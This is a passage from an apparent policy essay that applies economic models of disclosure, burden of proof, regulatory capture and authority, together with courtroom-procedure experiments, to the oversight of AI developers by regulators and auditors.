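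Placing the burden on the better-informed party can hold up safe models as well as dangerous ones. In the example with *t* = 0.5, an overseer that blocks every silent developer stops all twenty dangerous models but also holds up forty safe ones that nobody tested. Their developers could avoid this by testing, which is cheap for a large company but possibly not for a small one. Legislators writing AI bills face the same choice between risking blocking safe models and risking allowing dangerous ones.

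### Why two advocates may search harder than one investigator

In the models so far, the evidence already exists and the only difficulty is getting someone to reveal it. Often someone has to find it first, and Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued in *Advocates* that two partisans can be better at this than one neutral investigator. They considered investigators whose pay can depend on the final decision but not on how hard they searched, because nobody can observe their effort.

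For example, suppose an overseer is deciding whether to loosen or tighten the limits on an AI model. There is one piece of evidence to find for each option, and searching for either costs $1,000 worth of effort and succeeds 40 percent of the time. If only one piece is found, the overseer acts on it. The limits stay the same if neither is found, or if both are, because they cancel out.

A neutral investigator gets a bonus when the limits change, because a bonus for leaving them alone would reward him for not searching. If he looks for evidence on only one side, he has a 40 percent chance of earning the bonus. Searching both sides raises that chance to only 48 percent if he reports everything he finds, because evidence on one side cancels evidence on the other. The bonus must therefore be $12,500 for the second search to add $1,000 to his expected pay. He also has a reason to hide the second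 piece of evidence if he finds it, since reporting it would lose him the bonus.

Now the overseer hires two advocates and pays each a bonus only if the decision favors that advocate's side. Searching raises an advocate's chance of winning from zero to 24 percent, so a bonus of about $4,200 is enough to make searching worthwhile. The overseer expects to pay the two advocates about $2,000 in total, compared with $6,000 for the investigator. *Partisan Advocates* extends this argument and finds that partisans cost less than impartial agents even when the decision-maker can pay directly for information.

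The advocates in this example can search equally well. Suppose instead that the one arguing for tighter limits cannot see the training data and finds the evidence in it only one time in twenty. A larger bonus would make her try but would not give her access to the data. The overseer would hear mostly from the other side, and would be misled unless it knew how little she could see. Hiring an advocate for the public is therefore of limited use in AI oversight unless she has access to the developer's evidence.

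Kim found a trade-off when he compared experts hired by litigants with experts appointed by a judge. He assumed all experts are equally good and cost the same. Litigants will pay for an expert in some cases where a judge wouldn't, because the judge has to consider that a fallible expert may lead her to the wrong answer, whereas a litigant just wants to win. But for the same amount of advice, the judge decides more accurately with her own experts, since nobody has filtered what they tell her. So court-appointed experts do best when advice is cheap. American federal judges can already appoint experts but rarely do, partly because many think it would interfere with the adversarial process.

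Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, did not find either regime better overall. In their account, the parties are better informed, while an idealised judge is neutral. The adversarial court sees each side's most favourable piece of evidence and bases its estimate on the difference between the two, while the judge-led court averages a sample of the evidence.

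Relying on extreme estimates can work well. Suppose experts' estimates of some damage are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, and each side consults nine experts and presents the estimate that best supports its case. On average, the court hears $10,000 from one side and $90,000 from the other, and the midpoint is the correct $50,000. When estimates are spread evenly, the midpoint of the extremes can even be more precise than an average of the estimates. The midpoint performs much worse when outliers are common.

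The resource gap does more damage. If the defendant consults nine experts and the plaintiff can afford only one, the court hears $10,000 from the defendant's side and, on average, $50,000 from the plaintiff's. The midpoint falls to $30,000. A court could correct for this if it knew how many experts each side had consulted, but under the rules Gross describes it usually doesn't.

### Cross-examination and the right of reply

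In an adversarial procedure, the parties also attack each other's evidence. Lawyers have long praised cross-examination as a way to find the truth, but there has been little theory about how it does so. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models it as a fallible test of whether a party is hiding something.

In one model, a plaintiff has to prove a claim, and both sides decide how hard to look for evidence. There is always a first piece of evidence, which supports the correct side 70 percent of the time in the numerical example. Half the time there is also a second piece, which settles the matter. A plaintiff who finds both pieces shows only the first if the second hurts the claim. Unless the defendant has also found the second piece, the court can't tell this plaintiff from an honest one who had only one piece to show.

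The defendant's lawyer wants the plaintiff to fail the questioning whether or not he is honest. She therefore makes her questions as harsh as she can while a failure still counts as evidence against him. At the level of harshness that is best for her, a failure leaves the court exactly undecided, and the plaintiff loses because he has the burden of proof. In the example, 85 percent of dishonest plaintiffs fail, but so do 44 percent of honest ones. For a given amount of evidence, the court makes as many mistakes as before, but some of them now favour the defendant instead of the plaintiff.

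The parties then respond by looking less hard for evidence. The plaintiff's chance of finding it falls from 86 to 79 percent, because finding it is now less likely to win him the case. The defendant's chance falls from 50 to 31 percent, because questioning the plaintiff is a substitute for doing her own research. The court decides correctly 73.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.8 percent when it allows no cross-examination.

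A right of reply lets the plaintiff's own lawyer ask follow-up questions, which American lawyers call redirect examination. The opposing lawyer then no longer gains from an unfair line of attack. Only 5 percent of honest plaintiffs now fail, along with 55 percent of dishonest ones, and accuracy rises slightly, to 77.4 percent. But when Fluet and Lanzi assumed a different set of possible questions, which more readily made any plaintiff look dishonest, accuracy with a right of reply was 76.0 percent, slightly worse than with no questioning. Throughout their model, cross-examination without a reply makes decisions worse.

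When a party has no lawyer to conduct redirect, the judge can ask the follow-up questions herself. Fluet and Lanzi found that cross-examination followed by redirect has the same outcome as neutral questioning by a judge who can ask the same questions. This supports the active judge that Marcus and colleagues want for people without lawyers. If a landlord's lawyer cross-examines a tenant who has nobody to ask follow-up questions, she is worse off than under either arrangement, even though she formally has the same rights as the landlord.

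An auditor can end up in the same position if its contract ends before it can answer the developer's objections to the draft report. Readers will then see a challenge to the findings without knowing whether the auditor had a good response. But Fluet and Lanzi's model gives both lawyers the same skill and range of questions, so the benefit it finds wouldn't extend to an auditor who has a right of reply but no time to use it.

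### Spending as a contest

The parties in the models so far can generally pay for what they want to do. Parisi (2002), in *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation*, made spending itself decide part of the case. The plaintiff's award is a weighted average of what the judge finds independently and what the two sides' efforts produce:

award = *I* × *J* + (1 − *I*) × *A* × *P*/(*P* + *D*).

Here *J* is what the judge would award based on her own findings, *A* is the amount in dispute, and *P* and *D* are what the plaintiff and defendant spend. The weight *I* is 0 in a purely adversarial system and 1 in a purely judge-led one.

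In Parisi's model of a purely adversarial system, two equal parties fighting over $100,000 each spend $25,000. The plaintiff gets the same half-share as if both had spent a token amount, but if either side stopped spending, the other would take nearly everything. Giving the judge's findings half the weight cuts total spending from $50,000 to $25,000. Parisi expected the best system to rely on both judges and parties, because the parties' efforts also uncover facts. That would help explain why common-law and continental European procedures have grown more alike.

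His main results concern equal parties, but the formula also applies to unequal ones. If the plaintiff can spend only $4,000, the defendant's best reply is to spend $16,000, and the plaintiff's share drops from a half to a fifth, or $20,000. The defendant also spends less than before, because a weak opponent is cheaper to beat. Efficiency gained through experience, one of Galanter's advantages of repeat play, has a similar effect. If an insurer can get the same work done for a third of what it costs an accident victim, the insurer keeps three quarters of the disputed amount even when neither is short of money.

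Giving more weight to the judge can help the poorer plaintiff a great deal. If the judge's own findings would support an award of $80,000 and count for half, the plaintiff with $4,000 gets about $54,000. But if the judge can't discover anything and would award nothing on her own findings, the plaintiff gets about $14,000, less than under the purely adversarial system. An AI auditor that relies on the developer for its information is often in nearly the same position as this second judge.

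Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found a similar tension in criminal trials. Any given level of justice costs society less under the adversarial procedure, but what the parties can spend on investigation depends mainly on their own wealth. This can lead to poor decisions, higher costs and large inequalities. Under the judge-led procedure, the state controls all the spending, an advantage that may outweigh the extra cost. Because the problem is who pays, an adversarial system with well-funded public defenders would avoid much of it.

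### Which assumptions favour which procedure

Economists have generally leaned towards adversarial procedure, as Kim notes, but much of their support for it comes from models in which both sides can find the evidence and afford to present it. Experimenters have since tested whether people behave as the models predict. The table shows which procedure each assumption favours.

| If this is true | The models favour | Source |
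|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker knows that the party has the evidence and which way it wants the decision to go | Assuming the worst about silence; an opponent may be unnecessary | Milgrom and Roberts |
| Nobody can tell whether the party has the evidence | A duty to test that an outsider verifies | Dye, extended by the worked example |
| One side is much likelier to have the missing evidence, and the decision-maker knows which | A burden of proof on that side | Demougin and Fluet |
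| Two sides can search equally well, and nobody can observe their effort | Two advocates | Dewatripont and Tirole |
| Good neutral experts are cheap | Experts appointed by the judge | Kim |
| A party under cross-examination has no effective way to reply | No cross-examination, or follow-up questions from the judge | Fluet and Lanzi |
| Spending sways the result, one side is poor, and the judge can get the facts | More weight on the judge's own findings | Parisi, with a spending limit added |
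| Spending sways the result, one side is poor, and the judge cannot get the facts | Adversarial procedure, preferably with public money for the poorer side | Parisi, with a spending limit added; Demougin and Deffains on wealth |

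## Economic models of authority, discretion and capture

An overseer may have the legal right to decide but know so little that it approves whatever the party it oversees proposes. Or it may know a good deal but have reasons to keep quiet. Economists have modelled both problems, and their models support fixed rules in some conditions and discretion in others.

### The right to decide and control over decisions

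*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have limited control over their board, the board may defer to the top executives, and the executives often approve whatever the divisions propose.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look the same until someone investigates, and at least one is bad enough to make a blind choice unwise. The superior learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the superior knows, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it. If neither knows, nothing happens. The subordinate therefore decides with probability

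(1 − *E*)*e*.

Suppose the superior is an AI regulator and the subordinate is a developer that plans to release a model. The developer knows its model well, so assume *e* = 0.9. If the regulator has only a 10 percent chance of being informed, the developer in effect decides 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the time. If the regulator's chance rises to 40 percent, the developer still decides 0.6 × 0.9 = 54 percent of the time. The regulator's legal powers are the same in both cases. A similar gap between legal power and actual control can open wherever a regulator relies on a company's own staff, as American aviation authorities do when they certify aircraft.

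An uninformed regulator accepts the proposal because its other options are worse. Blindly imposing a different plan could turn out terribly, and doing nothing would lose whatever good the proposal might do. Aghion and Tirole assume that the subordinate's favourite project never leaves the superior worse off than no project at all, so the superior is right to accept it, even knowing that the subordinate chose it to suit himself.

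Suppose a release that the regulator hasn't examined has an 80 percent chance of bringing the public a benefit worth 10 and a 20 percent chance of doing harm worth 50. On average the public loses 2, so the regulator should refuse. It can do better than a flat refusal by requiring evidence that the release is safe. Aghion and Tirole note that when some projects are harmful and the subordinate has hard evidence, an uninformed superior can withhold approval until the subordinate shows that the proposed project isn't harmful. This burden of proof gives formal authority some force even when the superior lacks knowledge. A private auditor can't impose this burden because it can't block the release.

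The further a regulator's interests diverge from the developer's, the more it investigates, because an unexamined proposal is worth less to it. This holds even when accepting blindly is still better than refusing. But the developer may also tell the regulator less, because helping it investigate makes it more likely to impose its own favourite plan, which may not suit the developer. In the simplest version of the model, the developer volunteers information only if the chance that both sides prefer the same plan is greater than *e*, or 90% if *e* = 0.9. This is a serious problem for informal oversight, which relies heavily on what the developer volunteers.

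The same model offers an argument for advisory audits. A developer that nobody can overrule loses nothing by making its adviser better informed, and may get a useful suggestion when its own search fails. An auditor might therefore learn more because it can't block anything. Aghion and Tirole doubt that this result would hold in richer models, and their model leaves out the harm that a published finding could do to the developer.

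### When closer checking backfires

The figures of 81 and 54 percent hold *e* fixed, but in the model a subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him investigates less. With one simple assumption about the cost of effort, *e* equals 1 − *E*, which gives:

| | Regulator informed 10% of the time | Regulator informed 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Developer informed | 90% | 60% |
| Developer in effect decides | 81% | 36% |
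| Nobody informed | 9% | 24% |

Closer checking now takes more control away from the developer, but it also leaves more cases in which nobody knows anything. Whether the regulator gains depends on how far it can trust the developer. If the developer's favourite plan is worth half as much to the public as the best plan, closer checking raises the average result from 51 to 58 percent of the best possible, before subtracting the cost of checking. If it is worth nine tenths as much, closer checking lowers the average from 83 to 72 percent.

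This applies when the overseer needs the other side to search for something new, such as a risk that nobody has thought of. When everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax fraud, Aghion and Tirole accept that closer checking makes people behave better. A regulator could reasonably check closely whether a developer ran the tests it promised, and supervise the team that looks for unfamiliar dangers less closely.

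An overseer also loses control to the better-informed side when it is overloaded or rushed. A regulator that spreads its staff over four developers instead of one may end up knowing little about any of them. Thesis jury members who get involved only once the thesis is finished usually have to accept it, and an auditor who first sees a model a week before its release is in a similar position. Overseers check less carefully when a decision is more urgent, and they don't check at all if they trust the other side enough.

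Real authority is hard to measure. Researchers could count how often an overseer rejects proposals, but a subordinate who expects a rejection may never make the proposal. A regulator that rarely rejects anything may be ignorant, or it may be so well informed that firms only propose what it would accept.

### Supervisors who hide what they find

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior is honest and makes decisions herself. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, considered a principal who hires a supervisor to watch someone else. In his example, a factory owner has an engineer sample a worker's output and report the number of faulty pieces. If the engineer and worker can't make side deals, the owner can get honest reports cheaply by paying the engineer a fixed salary, since she gains nothing by lying. But if the worker's pay depends on the report and the worker can return favours,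 the two can agree to report few faults and share the gain. If the owner has no other evidence of quality, he then gains nothing by hiring the engineer.

The favours are rarely cash. Defence contractors hire officials they have dealt with, and can always claim they hired them for their talent. Workers can avoid causing trouble for a foreman who covers for them. A regulated company can refrain from criticising its regulator in public. Tirole relied on what he called casual evidence that such deals occur, including a French sociologist's studies of state enterprises where foremen sided with their workers.

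These understandings depend on repeated contact, so one remedy is to keep relationships short by rotating officials or bringing in outside consultants. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (DeChiara and Schwarz, 2023) models an agency whose experts come and go while the firm remains. Such a firm could still become known for hiring lenient experts, so rotation may not be enough.

Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, worked out how a legislature should respond to the problem. In their model, a firm knows whether its costs are low or high, and an agency sometimes finds out. The legislature sets the firm's contract but learns only what the agency reports. The agency can't fabricate evidence, but it can hide what it finds by claiming that its search failed. A low-cost firm will pay the agency to do this, because without the evidence the legislature has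 to offer terms that a high-cost firm could also accept.

Congress can stop the firm from trading favours for the agency's silence by rewarding the agency for evidence. Suppose silence is worth $10 million to the firm, and each dollar of benefit to the officials costs the firm two dollars because favours are indirect and risky. The firm can offer the officials at most $5 million in benefits, so the reward must be at least that large. Congress can also change the contract so that the firm gains less from silence. If the gain falls to $2 million, a reward of $1 million is enough.

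Laffont and Tirole found that Congress should do both. They measure an agency's discretion by how much the final decision depends on its report, and the threat of collusion is a reason to reduce that dependence. In their model, Congress does so by reimbursing more of the firm's costs when the agency reports nothing, which leaves the firm less profit to protect but also less reason to keep costs down. An AI law could similarly require certain security measures for every model above a given size, whatever officials report about it. A developer would then gain less by persuading officials to hide a bad result.

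Nobody pays bribes when Congress follows this policy, but the less efficient contract still leaves the public worse off. Capture can therefore be important even when scandals are rare, since the rules may be preventing it.

Governments find it hard to use large rewards to motivate officials. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993) attributes this to agencies having several goals, some of which they can't measure. A tax collector whose pay rises with revenue may harass taxpayers, and a safety official who earns a bonus for each serious finding has a reason to call trivial faults serious. Governments therefore rely more on rules.

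Rewarding a supervisor for findings also does nothing if the supervisor has stopped looking. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cases where the agent pays the supervisor not to monitor at all. The principal can ignore this kind of collusion if monitoring is cheap and likely to reveal something, but an auditor looking for hidden flaws in an AI model can't count on either condition.

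### What rules throw away

The case against rules, like the case for them, starts from the fact that the supervisor knows more than the people she reports to. A foreman may know that a worker had a good reason to be absent and still have no power to excuse him. Government buyers may be required to give most weight to price, because officials could use judgments of quality to favour a friend. They may then have to reject a supplier they know to be more reliable. In Tirole's view, the central feature of bureaucracy is that its members are not allowed to use information that affects other people, because nobody trusts them to use it honestly.

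Whether discretion works better than a fixed rule depends on how many officials are honest and how much they know. Suppose 20 of 100 AI models are dangerous, and a fixed rule catches 12 of them. An honest expert with discretion would catch 18, while a captured one would catch none. Discretion then catches more dangerous models on average only if more than two thirds of officials are honest. If honest officials are so poorly informed that they would catch only 13, more than 92 percent of officials must be honest. On these assumptions, a wide information gap strengthens the case for rules, because officials have less knowledge for a rule to leave unused. An experiment with pollution inspectors in India later tested how useful such discretion is in practice.

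Replacing officials' discretion with a rule requires someone who knows enough to write a good one. Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress wants what is best for the public, but admit that this is an oversimplification because interest groups influence legislators too. If officials depend on developers to tell them which tests matter, developers may shape the rule before anyone applies it. The rule can also go out of date, and an official without discretion must keep applying it.

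Rules can also shift collusion elsewhere. When the government reimburses a contractor's costs, it leaves less room for favouritism over the price, but the contractor has more to gain from corrupting the auditor who measures those costs. Likewise, if a developer may release an AI model only when it scores below some limit on a danger test, the developer has a strong interest in who runs the test and how.

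Rules can limit an official's discretion and still make use of some of her knowledge. Procurement rules often let an official choose a more expensive bidder if she explains her choice in detail. This duty to give reasons, one part of formality, controls discretion without abolishing it. A legislature could also set a minimum that officials can exceed but not waive. A developer then couldn't buy its way below the minimum, but an official free to add burdens could threaten to add them. Tirole makes this point about supervisors who can blackmail workers by threatening to fire them, and it is one reason rules sometimes protect the supervised party as well.

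### Adding a third party

Fixed rules and rotation make capture harder, but they also make it harder for officials and companies to cooperate. In *Tripartism*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) proposed keeping the cooperation and having a third party monitor it. They would give a public-interest group, such as an environmental organisation, the same information as the regulator, a seat at the negotiations, and the same right as the regulator to take the company to court.

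When only a regulator and a company are involved, the regulator may be the only outsider who knows about a violation it overlooks. A group with access to the same file could bring its own case or expose the regulator's deal with the company. The company would then have to satisfy both to keep the matter quiet, and a group that cares about the cause for its own sake may take a lot to win over. The regulator can also stay on good terms with the company, because it is no longer the only one able to punish violations.

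The proposal does less to close the information gap. A group that only reads the regulator's file learns nothing the regulator missed. Suppose instead that the group investigates independently, wants the same outcome as the regulator, and has the same 10 percent chance of being informed. A developer with *e* = 0.9 still decides 73 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent without the group. Aghion and Tirole add that overseers who share a goal may each leave the checking to the others.

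A third party can also be too strict. Ayres and Braithwaite concluded that some forms of capture are desirable. An inspector might overlook a paperwork offence if the company replaces a dangerous valve that the law doesn't cover. A third party that prosecuted every offence would end such bargains.

The company could try to capture the group too, through donations, paid advice or the promise of continued access. Even a group that takes nothing may want the public to stay ignorant. Laffont and Tirole describe a polluting firm and a group of environmentalists as "objective accomplices" because when Congress knows less about costs, the firm can make more profit, and output and pollution are lower. In that model, better-organised environmentalists raise the firm's profit, as long as Congress can't shut the firm down. By the same logic, campaigners who want an AI model banned would have a reason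 to help hide evidence that it is safe. But Laffont and Tirole allow that a group can help if it acts as a watchdog and brings in new information.

To deal with capture of the third party, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting rival groups compete for its place. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their work, argues that they underrate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and expresses doubt that their proposals would make regulation serve the general welfare better. Competition can remove a captured group only if its rivals can tell that it has been captured. In AI oversight, the rivals would probably need to see confidential test results to tell.

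## Laboratory experiments on adversarial and judge-led procedures

Experimenters who invent a legal case know what each party withheld and which verdict is right, which nobody can be sure of after a real trial. They can also run the same case through both an adversarial procedure and a judge-led one. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, both at the University of North Carolina, began publishing such experiments in the early 1970s, several with Allan Lind, then a graduate student. Economists later designed games that test the models of disclosure and spending more directly.

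### A judge who expects guilt

In 1972 Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested whether hearing two opposed advocates makes a decision-maker less likely to act on a prejudice. Volunteers had to decide whether a man's conduct was lawful. The experimenters first read half of them similar cases, most involving unlawful conduct, so that they would expect this man's conduct to be unlawful too. Everyone then heard fifty short statements of fact, half favourable to the man and half unfavourable. Some volunteers heard all fifty from one person, while others heard the favourable facts from a defence lawyer and the unfavourable ones from a prosecutor.

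In *Book Review*, an assessment of Thibaut and Walker's book about this research, Diamond and Zeisel (1977) report that hearing the earlier cases led to more guilty verdicts, but had less effect on volunteers who heard two advocates. One possible reason is that people trust a neutral presenter to be balanced and stop thinking critically, whereas they expect advocates to slant things. The side that spoke last also had more influence. An auditor whose contract gives the developer the last comment on a report may therefore be giving the developer more influence than it realises.

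The experiment changed only who read the facts aloud. Nobody had to find evidence, and both sides had the same amount. Damaska (1975), in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, argued that the way lawyers or judges question witnesses matters far less than who collects the evidence and who decides which facts are in dispute. The weaker party was a defendant facing a prejudiced judge, so the result lends some support to Delgado and colleagues. It has little bearing on a party that can't get the evidence.

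### Searching when the case looks bad

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973), 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers in a case about a tavern fight. One man had knocked his friend to the floor and thrown something at him, and the friend had stabbed him with a piece of glass. The question was whether the stabbing was self-defence. The students had five chances to buy facts with points that they believed were worth money. Each fact cost more than the last, as harder-to-find facts usually do in a real investigation. The students then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

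The experimenters told half the students to win for a client and said their pay would depend partly on the verdict. They told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and these students' pay did not depend on the verdict. They also varied the evidence so that 25, 50 or 75 percent of the facts a student bought favoured his side.

When the evidence was balanced or favourable to their side, the partisan students searched no harder than the neutral ones. When only a quarter of it was favourable, they bought 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for neutral students. So American legal theorists were only partly right that partisan lawyers investigate more thoroughly, since the partisan students did so only when most of the evidence was against them. The result also fits poorly with Dewatripont and Tirole's model, in which investigators search only if their pay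 depends on the decision. The neutral students had no such incentive and still searched as much in most conditions.

The experimenters then paired the students' choices to see what would have reached the judge. The table gives the approximate split of evidence for and against one side.

| What the lawyers found | Presented by two neutral lawyers | Presented by two partisans | Presented by a partisan for that side and a neutral lawyer |
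|---|---|---|---|
| 25–75 | 25–75 | 36–64 | 33–67 |
| 50–50 | 50–50 | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| 75–25 | 75–25 | 64–36 | 88–12 |

Two partisans made the weaker case look stronger than the evidence they had found justified. Lind and colleagues saw this as a safeguard, because the first facts that turn up may be unrepresentative. They admitted that when those facts are representative, it leads the judge to underestimate the stronger case.

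The underdog in this experiment had few facts in his favour, but he had the same chance to buy facts as his opponent, at the same prices. A tenant with a sound case and no lawyer has the opposite problem. The underdog is much closer to a developer whose model fails most of its safety tests, except that the developer also has plenty of money to look for favourable evidence. Setting an advocate for release against an advocate for caution could therefore make a dangerous model look safer.

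An audit is closer to the last column, because the developer is partisan and the auditor is neutral. In that column, the evidence shifted by roughly ten percentage points towards the partisan side, whichever side it had favored at first. The partisan students passed on nearly everything that helped them, while the neutral students probably passed on only some of what hurt the partisan side. The neutral students could also find the same facts as the partisans, which an auditor usually can't.

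Diamond and Zeisel doubted that real lawyers with weak cases would search for evidence as hard as the students did. Each student had only one case, whereas a public defender with dozens might negotiate pleas in the hopeless ones and spend her time on cases she could win.

A smaller finding was that partisans passed on more facts that hurt their own side when they faced another partisan than when they faced a neutral lawyer. Lind and colleagues suspected that the contest made partisans misread bad facts as good ones. Diamond and Zeisel suggested that partisans may have wanted to admit bad facts before the opponent could reveal them, as defence lawyers often do with a client's criminal record. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) makes Lind's explanation more plausible, since it argues that playing an adversarial role distorts how people interpret the evidence. If that is right, a developer's staff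 could give an auditor a sincere but wrong account of a failed test, and looking for signs of lying wouldn't help.

### One party with a secret

Neither experiment had an information gap between the two sides. In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) created such a gap by giving damaging information only to the party that ought to lose.

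In the experimental game, two parties dispute a sum of money before a referee. The experimenters called the party that should win Mr Right and the party that should lose Mr Wrong, who knows a fact that would discredit him. In the judge-led version, the referee controls both the search for facts and the decision, and the parties are only witnesses with an interest in the result. In the adversarial version, the parties develop and present all the facts, and the referee only decides the outcome.

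The experimenters also varied whether Mr Right knew nothing about the secret or had a clue to it. They compared the procedures on revelation (whether the secret came out) and on the accuracy of the referee's decision.

When only Mr Wrong knew anything about the secret, the judge-led procedure revealed more and led to more accurate decisions. When Mr Right also had a clue about it, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures. Mr Wrong had the secret in both conditions, so which procedure did better depended on what Mr Right, the less informed party, knew beforehand.

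A used-car sale illustrates a possible reason for the reversal. A buyer who has no idea that a car was once in a flood will ask about the mileage and the brakes. If the car smells musty, he will ask whether it has ever been under water, and he has good reason to keep asking if the seller is evasive. The adversarial procedure lets him ask the questions, which is useful only if he knows what to ask. In the judge-led procedure, he relies on the referee to ask the right question, so his clue may go unused. This explanation fits the results, but the reversal alone doesn't prove it.

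The result also adds to Milgrom and Roberts's argument about competition between interested parties. An opponent may not need to have the missing evidence, because a hint about where to look can be enough.

Most AI audits resemble the experimental condition without a clue, because nobody outside the developer knows about the failed test. On this evidence, an auditor with the power to question the developer's staff should learn more than an outside group invited to argue against release. That could change if an employee tipped off the group or users reported a strange failure, because the group would then know what to press for. An auditor who excluded the group would lose the benefit of its questions.

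A judge-led procedure also needs preparation. Damaska points out that a continental European judge can question witnesses effectively because she has a file summarising what each of them probably knows. An auditor who arrives without a list of the tests and the people who ran them does not know whom to ask about what.

*Nothing But the Truth* describes other experiments that favour competition. Experts with opposing interests made statements to volunteer jurors. Competition led the experts to tell the truth often enough for the jurors to make better decisions, although game theory predicted that the jurors would learn nothing useful. Two rival experts presumably both know their subject, so this setup is closer to the condition in which Mr Right has a clue. The result is less encouraging for an overseer whose only expert is paid by the developer.

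### When the secret stays hidden

Block and Parker (2004), in *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding*, tested Shin's claim that adversarial procedure is more accurate than judge-led procedure even when the damaging fact never comes out and the arbitrator must decide without it. Shin's reason is that the arbitrator can hold the better-informed side's silence against it.

The referees in the experiment didn't reason this way, and the judge-led procedure was more accurate. This is a serious problem for the theoretical case for adversarial procedure under a wide information gap, because the procedure's advantage depends on an inference that ordinary people may not make. It also strengthens the case for setting the burden of proof in advance, by statute or contract, so that the decision-maker doesn't have to work out what silence means.

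Referees in the adversarial version were also more inclined to split the money equally, as *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) had already reported. Dewatripont and Tirole's model had predicted this tendency to compromise. If $100 is at stake and Mr Wrong deserves none of it, an equal split gives him $50 for keeping his secret. For a tenant who is right but can't prove it, an equal split would be much better than losing. In AI oversight, though, the developer has the secret. A regulator that hears one side argue for release and the other for a ban might settle on a limited release, which would probably please a developer that had hidden a bad result.

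### Spending, settling and taking care

A later experiment tested predictions based on Parisi's model with 234 students in Lausanne, who played doctors and patients. Each doctor chose whether to pay for extra care, which cut the chance of harming the patient from 50 to 10 percent. If there was harm, the patient sued for 100 units of play money. Each side chose how much to spend on the case, and the bigger spender won, except that the side in the right had a head start. For example, a careless doctor had to outspend the patient by 20 units in the adversarial version and by 70 in the judge-led one, where the larger head start represented a judge whose own findings carry more weight. In some rounds the two could try to settle first.

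| | Adversarial | Judge-led |
|---|---|---|
| Average spending per side, no settlement stage | 53.1 | 40.6 |
| Spending the model predicted | 40 | 15 |
| Cases settled, when settlement was possible | 51.0% | 43.5% |
| Average settlement paid by careful doctors | 58.1 | 37.6 |
| Average settlement paid by careless doctors | 79.5 | 76.5 |
| Doctors who took care, no settlement stage | 44.6% | 56.0% |
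| Doctors who took care, settlement possible | 50.2% | 56.8% |

Giving the judge more weight reduced spending, but only by half as much as the model predicted. Under the adversarial rules, the two sides together spent about 106 units on a dispute worth 100. After settlement talks failed, they spent even more, almost 150 units together, perhaps because they were angry or because the toughest bargainers were the ones who didn't settle.

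Careful doctors won more often in the judge-led version and paid about a third less when they settled, while careless doctors paid nearly the same in both. The experiment provides weaker evidence that a stronger judge makes people more careful. The difference in care was statistically significant only in the rounds without settlement, and it disappeared after controlling for how much care had cost each doctor.

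The head start always went to the side in the right, so the game in effect assumed that the judge knew whether the doctor had been careful. The patient also knew, so there was no information gap for the judge to overcome. The experiment shows only how a well-informed judge can keep costs down and protect the party in the right.

### Feeling fairly treated

Thibaut and Walker's best-known finding is that people think a procedure is fairer when they control how their case is presented. In one of their studies, students accused of business espionage went through either an adversarial or a judge-led trial. Both the students and the observers preferred the adversarial trial. Diamond and Zeisel were impressed that students in France and Germany, where judges do most of the questioning, made the same choice as students in the United States and England.

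Another study tested the parts of the adversarial trial separately. The accused were more satisfied when there were two lawyers, when one was on their side and when they could choose that lawyer. Observers' satisfaction depended only on there being two lawyers. An active judge made no difference to how just the proceedings seemed, which is encouraging for Marcus and colleagues' proposal that judges should help people without lawyers.

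Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted control because it would help them get a fair result. Later studies found that people rated procedures as fairer when they could speak, even if they expected speaking to change nothing. Lind and Tom Tyler, the psychologist who surveyed Chicago residents, proposed that people also care about what a procedure implies about their standing in the group.

An experiment in *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts* shows that people can believe a procedure is more accurate when it is not. The experimenters led 111 male students to believe that they faced a charge of wrongdoing, which each knew to be false. After an adversarial or non-adversarial trial, they told each student that he had been found innocent or guilty. The students rated the adversarial procedure as fairer and its verdicts as more accurate and less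 biased, although the experimenters had chosen the verdicts and every guilty verdict was wrong.

People who had a full chance to speak may assume that nothing important is missing. A powerful party could exploit this by listening patiently and disclosing very little. For example, an auditor might spend a day presenting its concerns to a developer's board and feel that the board took it seriously, but still not know about a failed test.

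LaTour, Houlden and colleagues argued in *Procedure* that, in a democracy, people can't tell which procedures are acceptable without considering how participants see them. Perceptions also matter because people may refuse to obey decisions they think are unfair.

The ratings don't consistently favour one procedure. Two studies in *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* (Sevier, 2014) found that people expect less truth but more justice from the adversarial system than from the judge-led one. Their opinion of the adversarial system also depended heavily on the outcome, unlike their opinion of the judge-led system. These results conflict with the ratings of the 111 students, who thought the adversarial verdicts were more accurate whether or not they had won.

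In 1978, Thibaut and Walker recommended a judge-led procedure for purely scientific disputes, where the aim is to find the truth, and an adversarial one for legal disputes, where the aim is a just division between people. Sevier tested this in three experiments in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* (2020). Participants saw some legal questions as mainly about truth, such as who committed a murder, and others as mainly about justice, such as what the punishment should be. They were also more willing to accept a decision when the procedure suited the question.

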